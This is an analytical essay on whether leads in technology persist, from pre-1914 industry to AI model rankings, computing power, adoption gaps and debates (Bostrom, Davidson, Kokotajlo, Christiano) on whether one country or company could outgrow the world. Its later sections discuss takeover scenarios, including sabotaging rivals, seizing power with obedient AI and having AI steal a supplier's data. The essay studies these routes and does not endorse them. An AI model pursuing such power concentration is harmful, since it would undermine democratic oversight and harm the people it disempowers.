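Ding's clearest case is the United States and Germany before 1914. Germany had the better chemists and led an advanced industry that had begun with a British discovery, making nearly nine tenths of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet the United States became the most productive economy, which Ding attributes to machine tools and interchangeable parts. These spread from gun-making into sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. America had fewer outstanding scientists than Germany but trained large numbers of practical mechanical engineers, and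 common standards made it easier for one industry to use another's methods.

He finds the same pattern in two other periods. During the first Industrial Revolution, France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could install and adapt iron machinery. In the late twentieth century, Japan led in consumer electronics and for a time made about half the world's computer chips. Many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But American firms used computers across more of the economy, helped by a larger supply of software engineers. American productivity growth sped up after 1995, while Japan's did not.

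Three cases are too few to settle the question, and the winner usually had other advantages. The United States in 1913 had about 97 million people, a huge internal market and cheap natural resources, all of which favoured mass production regardless of the quality of its schools. Britain was ahead in both inventing and using machines, so its case doesn't separate the two very well. The Japanese case is stronger, because Japan led in the industries that should be decisive according to the rival theory.

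Ding's argument agrees with Comin and Mestieri's results, although he studied great powers and they studied mainly the gap between rich and poor countries. In both, when a technology arrives matters less than how thoroughly a country uses it. This helps late starters with good engineers and managers, who can make more use of an invention than the country it came from, but it offers little to countries without them.

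### Can a head start become a handicap?

Some writers go further and argue that starting first is itself a disadvantage. Thorstein Veblen, an American economist, argued this in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915). Britain had built its railways, terminals and factories early, to suit the needs of the time. Decades later its railways still used very small coal wagons, because larger ones would have needed new sidings, loading equipment and turntables. Germany could build everything to the newer, larger scale. In the 1930s the Dutch historian Jan Romein gave the idea its usual name, the handicap of a head start, after wondering why London still had gas street lamps when other cities had electric ones.

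Old equipment alone is not much of a handicap. Suppose an old machine costs 60 a year to run and a new one 40, and buying either adds the equivalent of 30 a year. A firm that already owns the old machine saves money by keeping it, because running it costs 60 a year and replacing it with the new type would cost 70. A newcomer has to buy a machine, so it chooses the new type at 70 over the old type at 90. The newcomer's factory is more modern, but its costs are higher. When the old machine wears out, the early starter buys the new type as well, and the two firms' costs become equal.

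British cotton mills may be an example. In 1913 about 87 per cent of American spindles were of the newer ring type, compared with 19 per cent in Britain, where most mills still used an older machine called the mule. Lars Sandberg's *American Rings and English Mules* (1969) argued that keeping mules made sense because Britain had plenty of skilled mule spinners and made finer yarn, for which mules were better. William Lazonick replied by blaming the structure of the industry. Separate firms spun the yarn and wove it, and yarn from ring machines was expensive to send from one to the other, so no firm could gain much by changing alone.

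A real handicap is more likely where the parts of a system depend on each other and have different owners. Charles Kindleberger's *Obsolescence and Technical Change* (1961) attributed Britain's small railway wagons to divided ownership. Collieries and merchants owned many of the wagons, while railway companies owned the track, so whoever paid for the change would have received only part of the benefit. Va Nee Van Vleck questioned even this example in 1997, arguing that small wagons suited British customers, who wanted small loads delivered close by, and that larger ones would have made onward delivery by cart and lorry more expensive.

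Politics may create a similar problem. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Mancur Olson argued that stable countries gradually accumulate lobbies, cartels and unions that protect existing ways of working. War and occupation had removed many of these groups in Germany and Japan but not in Britain, and both countries grew much faster than Britain after 1945. But they also had wartime damage to repair and American technology to copy, so they would have grown fast anyway.

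Skill with an old technology can also delay the switch to a new one. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993), by Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon, models how this can let a poorer country overtake the leader. A new technology is often worse at first than a mature one in experienced hands, so the leader, whose workers are good at the old method and earn high wages, has no reason to switch. A poorer country, with lower wages and no such experience, has reason to adopt the new method, and it overtakes the leader if that method eventually proves much more productive. This happens only if experience with the old method is of little use with the new one, because otherwise the leader keeps its advantage.

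The handicap can therefore affect a leader under particular conditions, and it affected Britain only partly, if at all. The United States has had the highest income per person of any large country for more than a century. Over that time its firms replaced steam engines with electric motors, railways with cars and lorries, and paper files with computers, in most cases sooner and more thoroughly than their rivals.

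## Do leads in artificial intelligence last?

An actor can lead in AI by developing the most capable model, controlling the most computing power, or using AI more than others do. The best model usually loses first place within about two months. Leads in computing power and rich countries' leads in using AI have lasted longer, although the data on use are poor.

### How long does the best model stay ahead?

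Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

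Those figures are for individual models, and a company that replaces its own best model still leads. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 held first place for a total of 194 days, from September 2024 to March 2025. Its o3-pro and then GPT-5 later held it for a total of 119 days. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. Companies' leads therefore last longer than the seven-week figure suggests, but Anthropic and Google have each taken first place from OpenAI at least once.

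Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch AI found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was six months if the open-weight model had to score higher, rather than too close to tell apart. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

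The average difference in scores was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The real gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public tests, and the leading developers of closed models don't always release their best ones.

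Every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months over that period, and by seven months on average. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then more than eight months old. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, scores 149.7, just below the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

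These figures don't show the gap clearly widening or narrowing. That fits the earlier models of copying, in which the gap can settle at a steady size. Nearly all the leading Chinese AI models have open weights, while the leading American ones are closed, so the national gap is largely the same as the gap between open and closed models.

### How much is a few months worth?

By the earlier formula, 2^(L/T), a four-month lag leaves the follower behind by a factor of 2 in anything that doubles every four months, and by a factor of about 1.5 in anything that doubles every seven.

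| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 14 months | 11.3 | 4.0 |

Both doubling times are realistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every seven months. It also estimates that doubling the computation used to train a model adds about 4.5 points to the model's score. A rise of 14 points a year is then equivalent to doubling training computation about every four months, although much of the actual improvement came from better methods.

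By the same conversion, the 8-point gap between open and closed models means that the developer of the best open-weight model would have needed about 3.4 times as much computation to match the best closed model using the same methods.

Nobody knows how much power such a factor provides. Last year's model is good enough for many purposes, such as translating a letter. But in a direct contest, such as finding flaws in software before an opponent does, a small advantage might matter much more. In the ratio form of the contest formula, a factor of 3.4 gives the leader a 77 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, and 98 per cent if m is 3.

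### Who has the computing power?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the data and China about 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the data cover only some 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. Companies' share rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. Most of the American lead therefore belongs to a few companies under American law.

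Matching the largest machine also became much more expensive. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading supercomputers doubled every year. In March 2025 the largest, xAI's Colossus, contained about 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion.

Early purchases don't protect a lead for long, because total computing power grows so fast. If it doubles every seven months, everything in use two years ago equals only about 9 per cent of what is in use today. If a country has 75 per cent of the total but gets only half of the new chips, its share will fall to 62.5 per cent in seven months and to about 56 per cent in fourteen.

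A leader therefore has to keep buying chips, and its lead can help pay for them. Better models bring in more revenue, which the developer can spend on more chips to train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already operates within companies. But outside investors still provide most of the money that AI developers spend, so a late starter that can convince investors may be able to buy chips before it has much to sell.

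Computing power also helps a developer discover better methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. A follower can copy some of the results without repeating the experiments.

A developer with few chips might not catch up even by copying every method perfectly, because some methods work much better at large scale. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, better algorithms made training 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones. After three years at those rates, a developer that always trained the largest models would have gained 4.6 times as much efficiency as one that always trained small ones, even if both knew every method.

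### Do shortages favour early buyers?

When chips or memory are scarce, whoever ordered first has an advantage over a late starter with just as much money. In October 2025 SK Hynix, a major maker of memory for AI chips, announced that customers had already booked its whole output for 2026. Anyone who came later had to wait, outbid someone or find another supplier. Such a shortage limits everyone, but only temporarily, because contracts expire and manufacturers build new factories.

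A leader can also run short of the resources that AI growth needs. In Clancy and Naugle's model of competition between countries, these are chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, and each takes a different amount of time to expand. A country with plenty of chips may still lack the electricity to run them. The model is qualitative and contains no estimates, but it fits the current rivalry between the United States and China. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so a shortage of electricity would tend to reduce the American lead, while a shortage of chips tends to preserve it.

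The same shortage can affect countries and companies differently. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite *The Economist*, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This opposition slows the United States as a whole but favours American companies that already have sites over those still looking for them.

### Is the gap in use widening?

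Microsoft estimates that 17.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026). The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 70.1 per cent. The United States ranked 21st, with 31.3 per cent, although its companies make the leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives rates under 10 per cent for many lower-income economies.

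Some leaders are still widening their lead. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), an earlier paper which used the same measure, put the United Arab Emirates at 59 per cent and the world at 15 per cent. The Emirates have since gained about 11 percentage points and the world about 3.

Whether rich countries as a group are moving further ahead of poor ones in AI use depends on how one measures the gap. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes a widening divide, because use grew nearly twice as fast in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) as in the Global South in the second half of 2025. It rose from 22.9 to 24.7 per cent in the North and from 13.1 to 14.1 per cent in the South. The difference grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, but the North's rate stayed at about 1.75 times the South's.

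The ratio should eventually shrink, because no country can go above 100 per cent. Use could still be unequal, since a person who asks one question a month counts as much as one who works with AI all day. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* compares visits to ChatGPT per internet user, which captures more of the difference. In May 2025, high-income countries had nearly 50 times as many visits per user as low-income countries, and 8 times as many as lower-middle-income ones. Part of the gap is due to people in some countries preferring other AI services. But the pattern resembles Comin and Mestieri's results for earlier technologies, which reached poor countries soon after rich ones but stayed scarce there.

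Anthropic found a similar link with income among users of its Claude models. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would suggest, and Canada 2.9 times. Coding made up more than half of use in India, compared with about a third worldwide, while countries with high use applied Claude more widely in education, science and business. Anthropic warns that if the countries with high use also gain more productivity from AI, poorer countries' recent catch-up growth could reverse.

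Microsoft and Anthropic have a commercial interest, because they sell the products whose wider use would close the gap. Much is also missing from their data. According to TechCentral.ie, Microsoft relies mainly on Windows computers and its own services, such as Bing and Copilot, so its data only partly cover Apple devices and lack consolidated figures for Russia, Iran and China. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also found that poor countries use language models less, but they too used data from Windows devices. The figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* come largely from the same kind of data. The World Bank's comparison is more independent, because it uses website traffic.

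TechCentral.ie reports that Microsoft attributes the divide to poor access to electricity and the internet, a lack of basic digital skills, and models that work best in English. Models' better performance in other languages has already helped some Asian countries catch up.

So far, differences in AI use can't have changed countries' relative output much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine tenths of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

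### Could AI cause a second Great Divergence?

In January 2026 the White House Council of Economic Advisers took up this question in its report on AI and the Great Divergence. The council starts with the original divergence, then points out that some countries are already well ahead in AI investment, performance and use, and that many of these measures double every few months. If AI turns out to be as important as industrialisation was, countries could diverge again.

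The council acknowledges that AI's future effects are uncertain and concentrates on what it can measure today. Investment and model performance show who spends most and builds the best systems, but not necessarily who gains most, since a country can also benefit from AI that it buys. In the earlier model of a delayed boost to growth, incomes diverge permanently only if the late starters get the boost years later or get a smaller one.

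The report also has a political purpose. It ends with the measures President Trump is taking to keep America ahead and quotes his declaration that America will win the AI race. CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence* summarises the report's conclusion as faster divergence, with the United States benefiting most, and from this point of view divergence is a reason to be on the winning side.

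The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had published *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), which focuses on Asia and the Pacific, a month earlier. It uses the same historical comparison but puts more weight on where countries start. Countries with reliable electricity, fast internet, skilled workers and capable governments can put AI to use quickly, while others may have to build all of this first. The UNDP warns that AI could therefore reverse decades of progress by poorer countries in narrowing the gap with richer ones. It wants governments to invest in these foundations and spread access more widely. The UNDP exists to support such work, so it too has an interest in the conclusion.

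*The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), uses a model of the world economy in which a country's gains depend on its mix of industries, its preparedness, and its access to data and technology. By its rough estimate, AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. The effect on relative incomes would still be modest if the boost were small everywhere. If AI added 0.5 percentage points a year to growth in rich countries and 0.2 in poor ones, it would raise the ratio of rich-country to poor-country incomes by only about 3 per cent in a decade.

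### Could small technical gaps become large ones?

Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI developers with relatively small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in capability and in power over the world. This could happen during what they call self-sustaining acceleration, when AI speeds up AI research so much that progress accelerates even without more researchers or chips. In the terms used earlier, the growth order would be above 1.

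Their model centres on a loop. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The loop accelerates on its own if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1, because they estimate that both have roughly tripled each year.
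- The proportional increase in research effort that comes from a model one point higher on Epoch AI's index. They have almost no direct evidence for this number.
- The effect of better algorithms on the index, which they put at 6.5 points for each unit on a natural logarithmic scale.

The second number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

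Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity has actually risen by no more than about 9 per cent for each point on the index. When Anthropic released its coding tool in early 2025, it was unclear whether such tools made engineers faster at all. About a year later, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the index between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold improvement works out at about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the benefit, and a twofold improvement would mean only about 4 per cent a point.

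They conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but that the loop seems to be getting stronger. The conclusion is fragile because the threshold depends on uncertain estimates. One estimate they list is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent figure.

An acceleration could also be narrow or brief. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, so research on algorithms might speed up long before the rest of the economy does. If AI improved only some parts of the training process, the other parts would soon limit overall progress, and a shortage of chips for experiments could too.

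The model includes no rival developers, so the warning about power is not one of its results. How far a follower would fall behind depends on how quickly it could copy the leader. If it stayed four months behind while the leader's progress sped up from one doubling every four months to one every month, the ratio between them would grow from 2 to 16. Public rankings might not show this gap, because a leader could keep its best AI model for its own research.

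## Could one country or company outgrow the rest of the world?

A country could outgrow all the others combined if economies grew faster as they got larger and it already produced more than half of world output. It would also have to stop its technology from spreading. A company would have much less time and would need factories that could double in number every few weeks. Whether a lead of a few months would be enough depends mainly on how fast AI can transform physical industry.

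### How far ahead must a front-runner be?

Nick Bostrom wrote about the decisive strategic advantage in a 2014 book on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. An actor that used this advantage to suppress every rival would create what he calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-maker at the top.

The lead a country or company needs to outgrow the rest of the world depends on how long the takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) lasts. Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes almost six months before its rival begins. If it lasts ten years, the two projects overlap for nine and a half years. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting months might or might not let one project outgrow the rest. He considered a fast or medium takeoff likely but didn't exclude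 a slow one, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of his argument.

He also expected progress to speed up after a crossover, the point at which AI does most of the work of improving AI. This makes a decisive advantage more likely "even if the takeoff is not fast", in his words as quoted in *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post about the relevant chapter. The leader pulls ahead in the time between its own crossover and its rival's. If AI research output doubled every month after the crossover, the leader could have up to 64 times the output of a rival that crossed six months later.

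Bostrom's argument is about AI projects and leaves open how a lead in research becomes control over armies, factories and land. Tom Davidson tries to answer part of that question with an argument from economic growth.

### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

In his Forethought essay, Davidson first considers countries that neither trade with nor copy each other. After AGI, an economy can turn its output into more labour by building computers and robots, and that labour produces more output. He expects this loop to make growth superexponential, so that the largest country grows fastest.

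Suppose one country's economy is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow at 3 per cent a year. The smaller one is about 14 years behind. If growth speeds up until both double their output every two years, and the smaller one is still 14 years behind, the larger one will be seven doublings ahead. It will be 128 times as large and produce more than 99 per cent of their combined output.

Davidson then drops the assumption that countries don't trade. Countries that trade extensively grow more like one large economy, so the largest bloc grows fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world combined.

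Davidson doubts that the United States could gain a majority of world output by making separate trade deals with other countries. Without trade, its share would eventually shrink towards zero, so its negotiating position is weak, and an obvious fair deal would keep everyone's share constant. The United States has also traded for a century without gaining a majority.

He thinks a lead in AI might let one country outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1 per cent to 8 per cent. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined. An eightfold rise in that ratio would give the United States roughly 70 per cent of world output. The same calculation gives China about two thirds.

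The comparison overstates how much industrialisation raised Britain's share, because much of the rise came before the Industrial Revolution. On Maddison's estimates, a rise like Britain's from 1700 to 1870 would take the United States to about 52 per cent of world output, while one like Britain's from 1820 to 1870 would take it to only about 39 per cent. Britain also never had to outgrow the rest of the world while already being the largest economy.

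A bloc of countries would start closer to a majority than a single country would. Davidson's rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent. Losing any one member would end that majority unless AI had already raised the bloc's share.

A leader that passes half of world output doesn't quickly become dominant, either. The table shows how much the leader's economy must grow to reach 90 or 99 per cent of world output, assuming hyperbolic growth (a growth order of 2) and no trade or copying between the leader and the rest.

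| Leader's starting share | Growth needed for 90% | Growth needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 196-fold | 2,400-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold | 196-fold |
| 70% | 6-fold | 74-fold |

With a growth order of 1.5, a leader that starts at 60 per cent would have to grow about 80-fold to reach 90 per cent, instead of 16-fold. A leader with a bare majority could easily reach the limits of technology or resources before it outgrew the rest of the world.

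### The cost of cutting off trade

No country makes everything it needs, and a leader that stopped trading would have to rebuild whole industries. Davidson considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. In that case, a leader that had more than half of world output would keep that share and still be on course to outgrow the rest.

The loss would matter less if growth were fast. An economy that doubles every thirty years needs about 48 years to recover from a fall to a third of its size. One that doubles every year needs 19 months, and one that doubles every week needs 11 days. Davidson thinks a government might accept a few weeks of slower growth in return for lasting economic dominance. It might avoid that slowdown, because threatening a break could win it a trade deal that preserves its lead. He finds it especially plausible that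 the leader would separate gradually, so that its output never falls but grows more slowly for a while.

The weak point is the assumption that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output loses two thirds of it and the rest of the world loses half, they end up equal. A leader that depends on foreign chipmaking machines might well lose a larger proportion than its rivals.

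Timing is also a problem for a leader that wants to stop trading. It depends most on foreign suppliers at the start, before AI has sped up its factories, and recovering from their loss would take longest then. If it waits until growth is fast, it has to trade in the meantime, which spreads technology.

### Would the leader's technology spread anyway?

Davidson is least sure about this objection, and he finds it fairly convincing. He expects foreign factories to build many of the first advanced robots with the help of American AI. AI companies would compete for this business, because AI labour is worth most when combined with machines, workers and raw materials. These robots would help build the next generation, so later robots would tend to appear in the same places.

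Who profits depends on how much the AI companies compete. A single seller could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gain, but if several companies compete, the owners of the foreign factories might keep most of it. Davidson also suggests that American companies might buy up those factories over time, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy new products. The host country would then gain less power from the factories than one might expect from their location.

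The leader's government could forbid such sales. But each one benefits both the buyer and the seller, while the harm to the leader's relative position falls on the whole country. The buyer's country learns how to make the product itself, and the price doesn't include the value of that knowledge. The government could in principle allow only sales whose price does include it, but that would take more coordination than the United States has. A ban would cost its AI companies revenue and might send customers to Chinese competitors.

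It would also make Americans poorer in the short run and shut out other democracies, which many Americans would oppose. Davidson describes two situations in which a government might do it anyway. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, so that it would no longer need other people's cooperation. Or the United States and its allies could extend today's chip controls to exclude authoritarian countries from advanced AI. He considers the second more likely. China could lead a similar bloc if it were ahead in AI.

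### Could the winners split again?

Suppose 100 people each control an equal part of the world economy. If larger economies grow faster, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, the majority would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Anyone who joined the first bloc would have reason to fear being left behind in a later round, so people might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody.

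Davidson gives several reasons why this fear might not stop them. Some people take such risks, as coup plotters do. Members of a bloc might also use AI to make binding promises not to split. He finds two other reasons more persuasive. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together if no smaller group within it had a similar cause to unite around, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

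Ideology looks less reassuring for the bloc he has in mind, the United States and its allies. By his figures, the United States produces almost exactly half of the bloc's output. Once the bloc had outgrown the rest of the world, the United States would need only a slight further gain to be able to outgrow its partners. The allies would have to trust every future American government, or demand protection before agreeing to take part.

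Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort, and he is unsure whether an American-led bloc could pass 90 per cent of world output.

Davidson's analysis leaves out war and the threat of it, which weakens his argument that economic size leads to domination. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, pointed out to him that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but America can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that this was an oversight, but replied that such a large economic lead would probably bring technology that could eventually disable a nuclear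 deterrent.

He argues that growth in space could make a lead last, but other researchers doubt that it would be decisive. In an abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse give about an 85 per cent chance that such growth would bring the first mover a large but recoverable lead, and about a 5 per cent chance that it would enable a decisive strategic advantage.

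### One company against the rest of the world

A company could avoid some of these problems because it can act as a single organization. It has no domestic competitors to restrain and can refuse any sale that would help others catch up. Davidson thinks it is unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the world.

A country or company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. The first company to automate AI research might make a burst of progress and then protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips. It could afford them if better products attracted more investment or if its methods got more out of each chip. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. If AI did nearly all the world's cognitive work, a company with this monopoly would control nearly all of it.

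Cognitive work alone doesn't produce most of the world's output, so the company would also need more physical capital (factories, machines and buildings) than everyone else combined. Davidson estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it, or four years of world output. No company could buy that much, since even $1 trillion a year is more than the American government spends on physical capital.

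It would therefore have to start with a smaller amount and multiply it. Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If the capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion. The table shows how this total changes with the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
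|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson himself estimates that each doubling would take about a year just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have less than half a per cent of the world's capital when its monopoly ended. He originally bet against monthly doubling for that reason.

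He later revised this, because the company wouldn't stop improving its AI at human level. The company might first go through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software in a loop until the gains run out. The AI that then designed its robots would be far more capable than the first AGI, and the company would have had more time to experiment. In a discussion of the essay, Davidson suggested that the most plausible version involves a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that initially double every month, then faster. But at a steady monthly rate, that capital would reach only $16 trillion in six months. To pass $400 trillion, it would have to double every 17 days on average. He said he would still bet against the company, though less confidently than before.

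The $400 trillion threshold may be too high, since much of the world's capital is buildings and roads, which can't make robots. If only a tenth of that capital mattered for further growth, the company in the original example could succeed with a doubling every seven weeks. But its competitors could buy robots too, unless the company refused to sell any, and then it would have to find other income.

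The company would also need its government to let all this happen. Davidson expects it to lobby, fight antitrust cases in court and try to make officials dependent on its services, but the government would have strong security reasons to intervene. Nine months is a short time for such a dispute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to progress continuing at its usual pace while people are awake for only 100 minutes a day.

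If governments failed to act in time, the harm might extend to politics. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores the possibility that AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be very damaging.

### Could a small country do it with a few months' lead?

After the essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo and Davidson debated how much copying would help late starters. Kokotajlo argued that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large enough head start in an intelligence explosion and other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. He thought a lead of years would certainly be enough and a lead of months might be.

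His main reason was that people can copy technology only at human speed. If a leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than it does today, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take a new product apart, understand it and build their own, and by then it would be obsolete. Secrets would also be easier to keep, because AI systems would do the sensitive research and no human spy could join them.

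Davidson replied that if AI speeds up invention, it should speed up copying too. Those who copy a product can examine it, which gives them more clues than the inventor had. He also thought that spies and hackers account for only a small part of the spread of technology, and that sales and publications matter more.

Much of this disagreement disappeared when Davidson and Kokotajlo noticed that they were imagining different followers. Davidson had assumed that Germany, for example, would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo had imagined followers relying on human engineers or much weaker AI. The question is whether the copying rate discussed earlier rises with the leader's growth rate.

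Kokotajlo pointed to AI 2027, a scenario he helped write, in which a project six months behind still hasn't matched the best human researchers when the leader's AI is speeding up research a hundredfold. Davidson conceded that such a gap might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He agreed it was plausible that Germany would then copy too slowly.

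But he expected the software explosion to slow down. Followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and they would have time to catch up if the transformation of industry still had years to go. Kokotajlo thought that transformation would begin before the software explosion ended, so by the time others matched the leader's AI, the leader might already have most of the capital that matters for further growth.

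He tested the idea with a scenario about Israel. In his first version, Israel had 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much. He withdrew it at once, because with that much computing power the United States would soon catch up. He then assumed instead that Israel had superintelligence and that the United States needed six more months to get it. Israel would sell software, drugs and other products, use the income to buy materials, and convert its factories to build robots. If everything moved a hundred times faster than normal, six months would equal a fifty-year lead in military technology.

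The withdrawn version is the more realistic one, and it shows that many conditions would have to be met for a small country to outgrow the world. Davidson also questioned whether the whole country would benefit. An Israeli AI company would do most of its business with firms abroad, so Israel would outgrow the world only if the company did so by itself or worked closely with the government.

The two also disagreed about suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Davidson argued that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo suggested that a superintelligent AI could buy the company, hire away its staff, steal its data or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would reach secrets that ASML keeps offline or in people's heads, and thought that rebuilding its production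 through its suppliers would take many months.

Davidson considered sabotage the best argument for Kokotajlo's view. If the leader could keep everyone else from developing superintelligence for years, ASML could not wait for a better offer. That would also make a decisive strategic advantage much more likely, though the leader would not have gained it through growth alone.

Kokotajlo and Davidson's disagreement depends largely on how fast robots could multiply with superintelligent help, and neither has evidence about this. Kokotajlo put the chance that AI could design and build something like self-copying nanotechnology in under three months at between 5 and 50 per cent, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5 per cent. If it takes years instead, a six-month lead gives a small country little chance of outgrowing the rest of the world.

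### Why Paul Christiano doubts that one project pulls far ahead

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questions whether such a gap would open. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build slightly worse AI first. That AI would already transform the economy. By the time the best system arrived, the world would be growing almost as fast, and be almost as well armed, as that system could make it.

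He called this a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That would still be much faster than now, when doubling takes more than twenty years.

One objection comes from human evolution. Human brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans built a civilisation, which suggests that a small improvement in intelligence can suddenly have huge effects. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could appear abruptly as a side effect. He argues that AI developers aim at useful abilities all the time, so they should find the intermediate steps.

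A dominant leader could still emerge even if progress is gradual across the world. In his article on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of gradual but much faster progress, yet gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that some great powers of the past three centuries could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier, and imagined the German forces of 1939 arriving in 1910 as an example. He therefore thought a much shorter lead would be enough once progress had sped up.

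He also argued that such a project need not innovate faster than everyone else combined. Suppose every project can use all published ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets then has the most ideas to work with, even if it makes only a small fraction of all discoveries.

Kokotajlo later weakened this reasoning by distinguishing a lead in ideas from a lead in years. Published research speeds up every project, so the same number of secret ideas gives a shorter lead in years. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares this research to a strong wind that pushes two cars equally. Keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one at a normal pace. Kokotajlo thought a single company might still keep such a lead if it did about 30 per cent of the research that matters.

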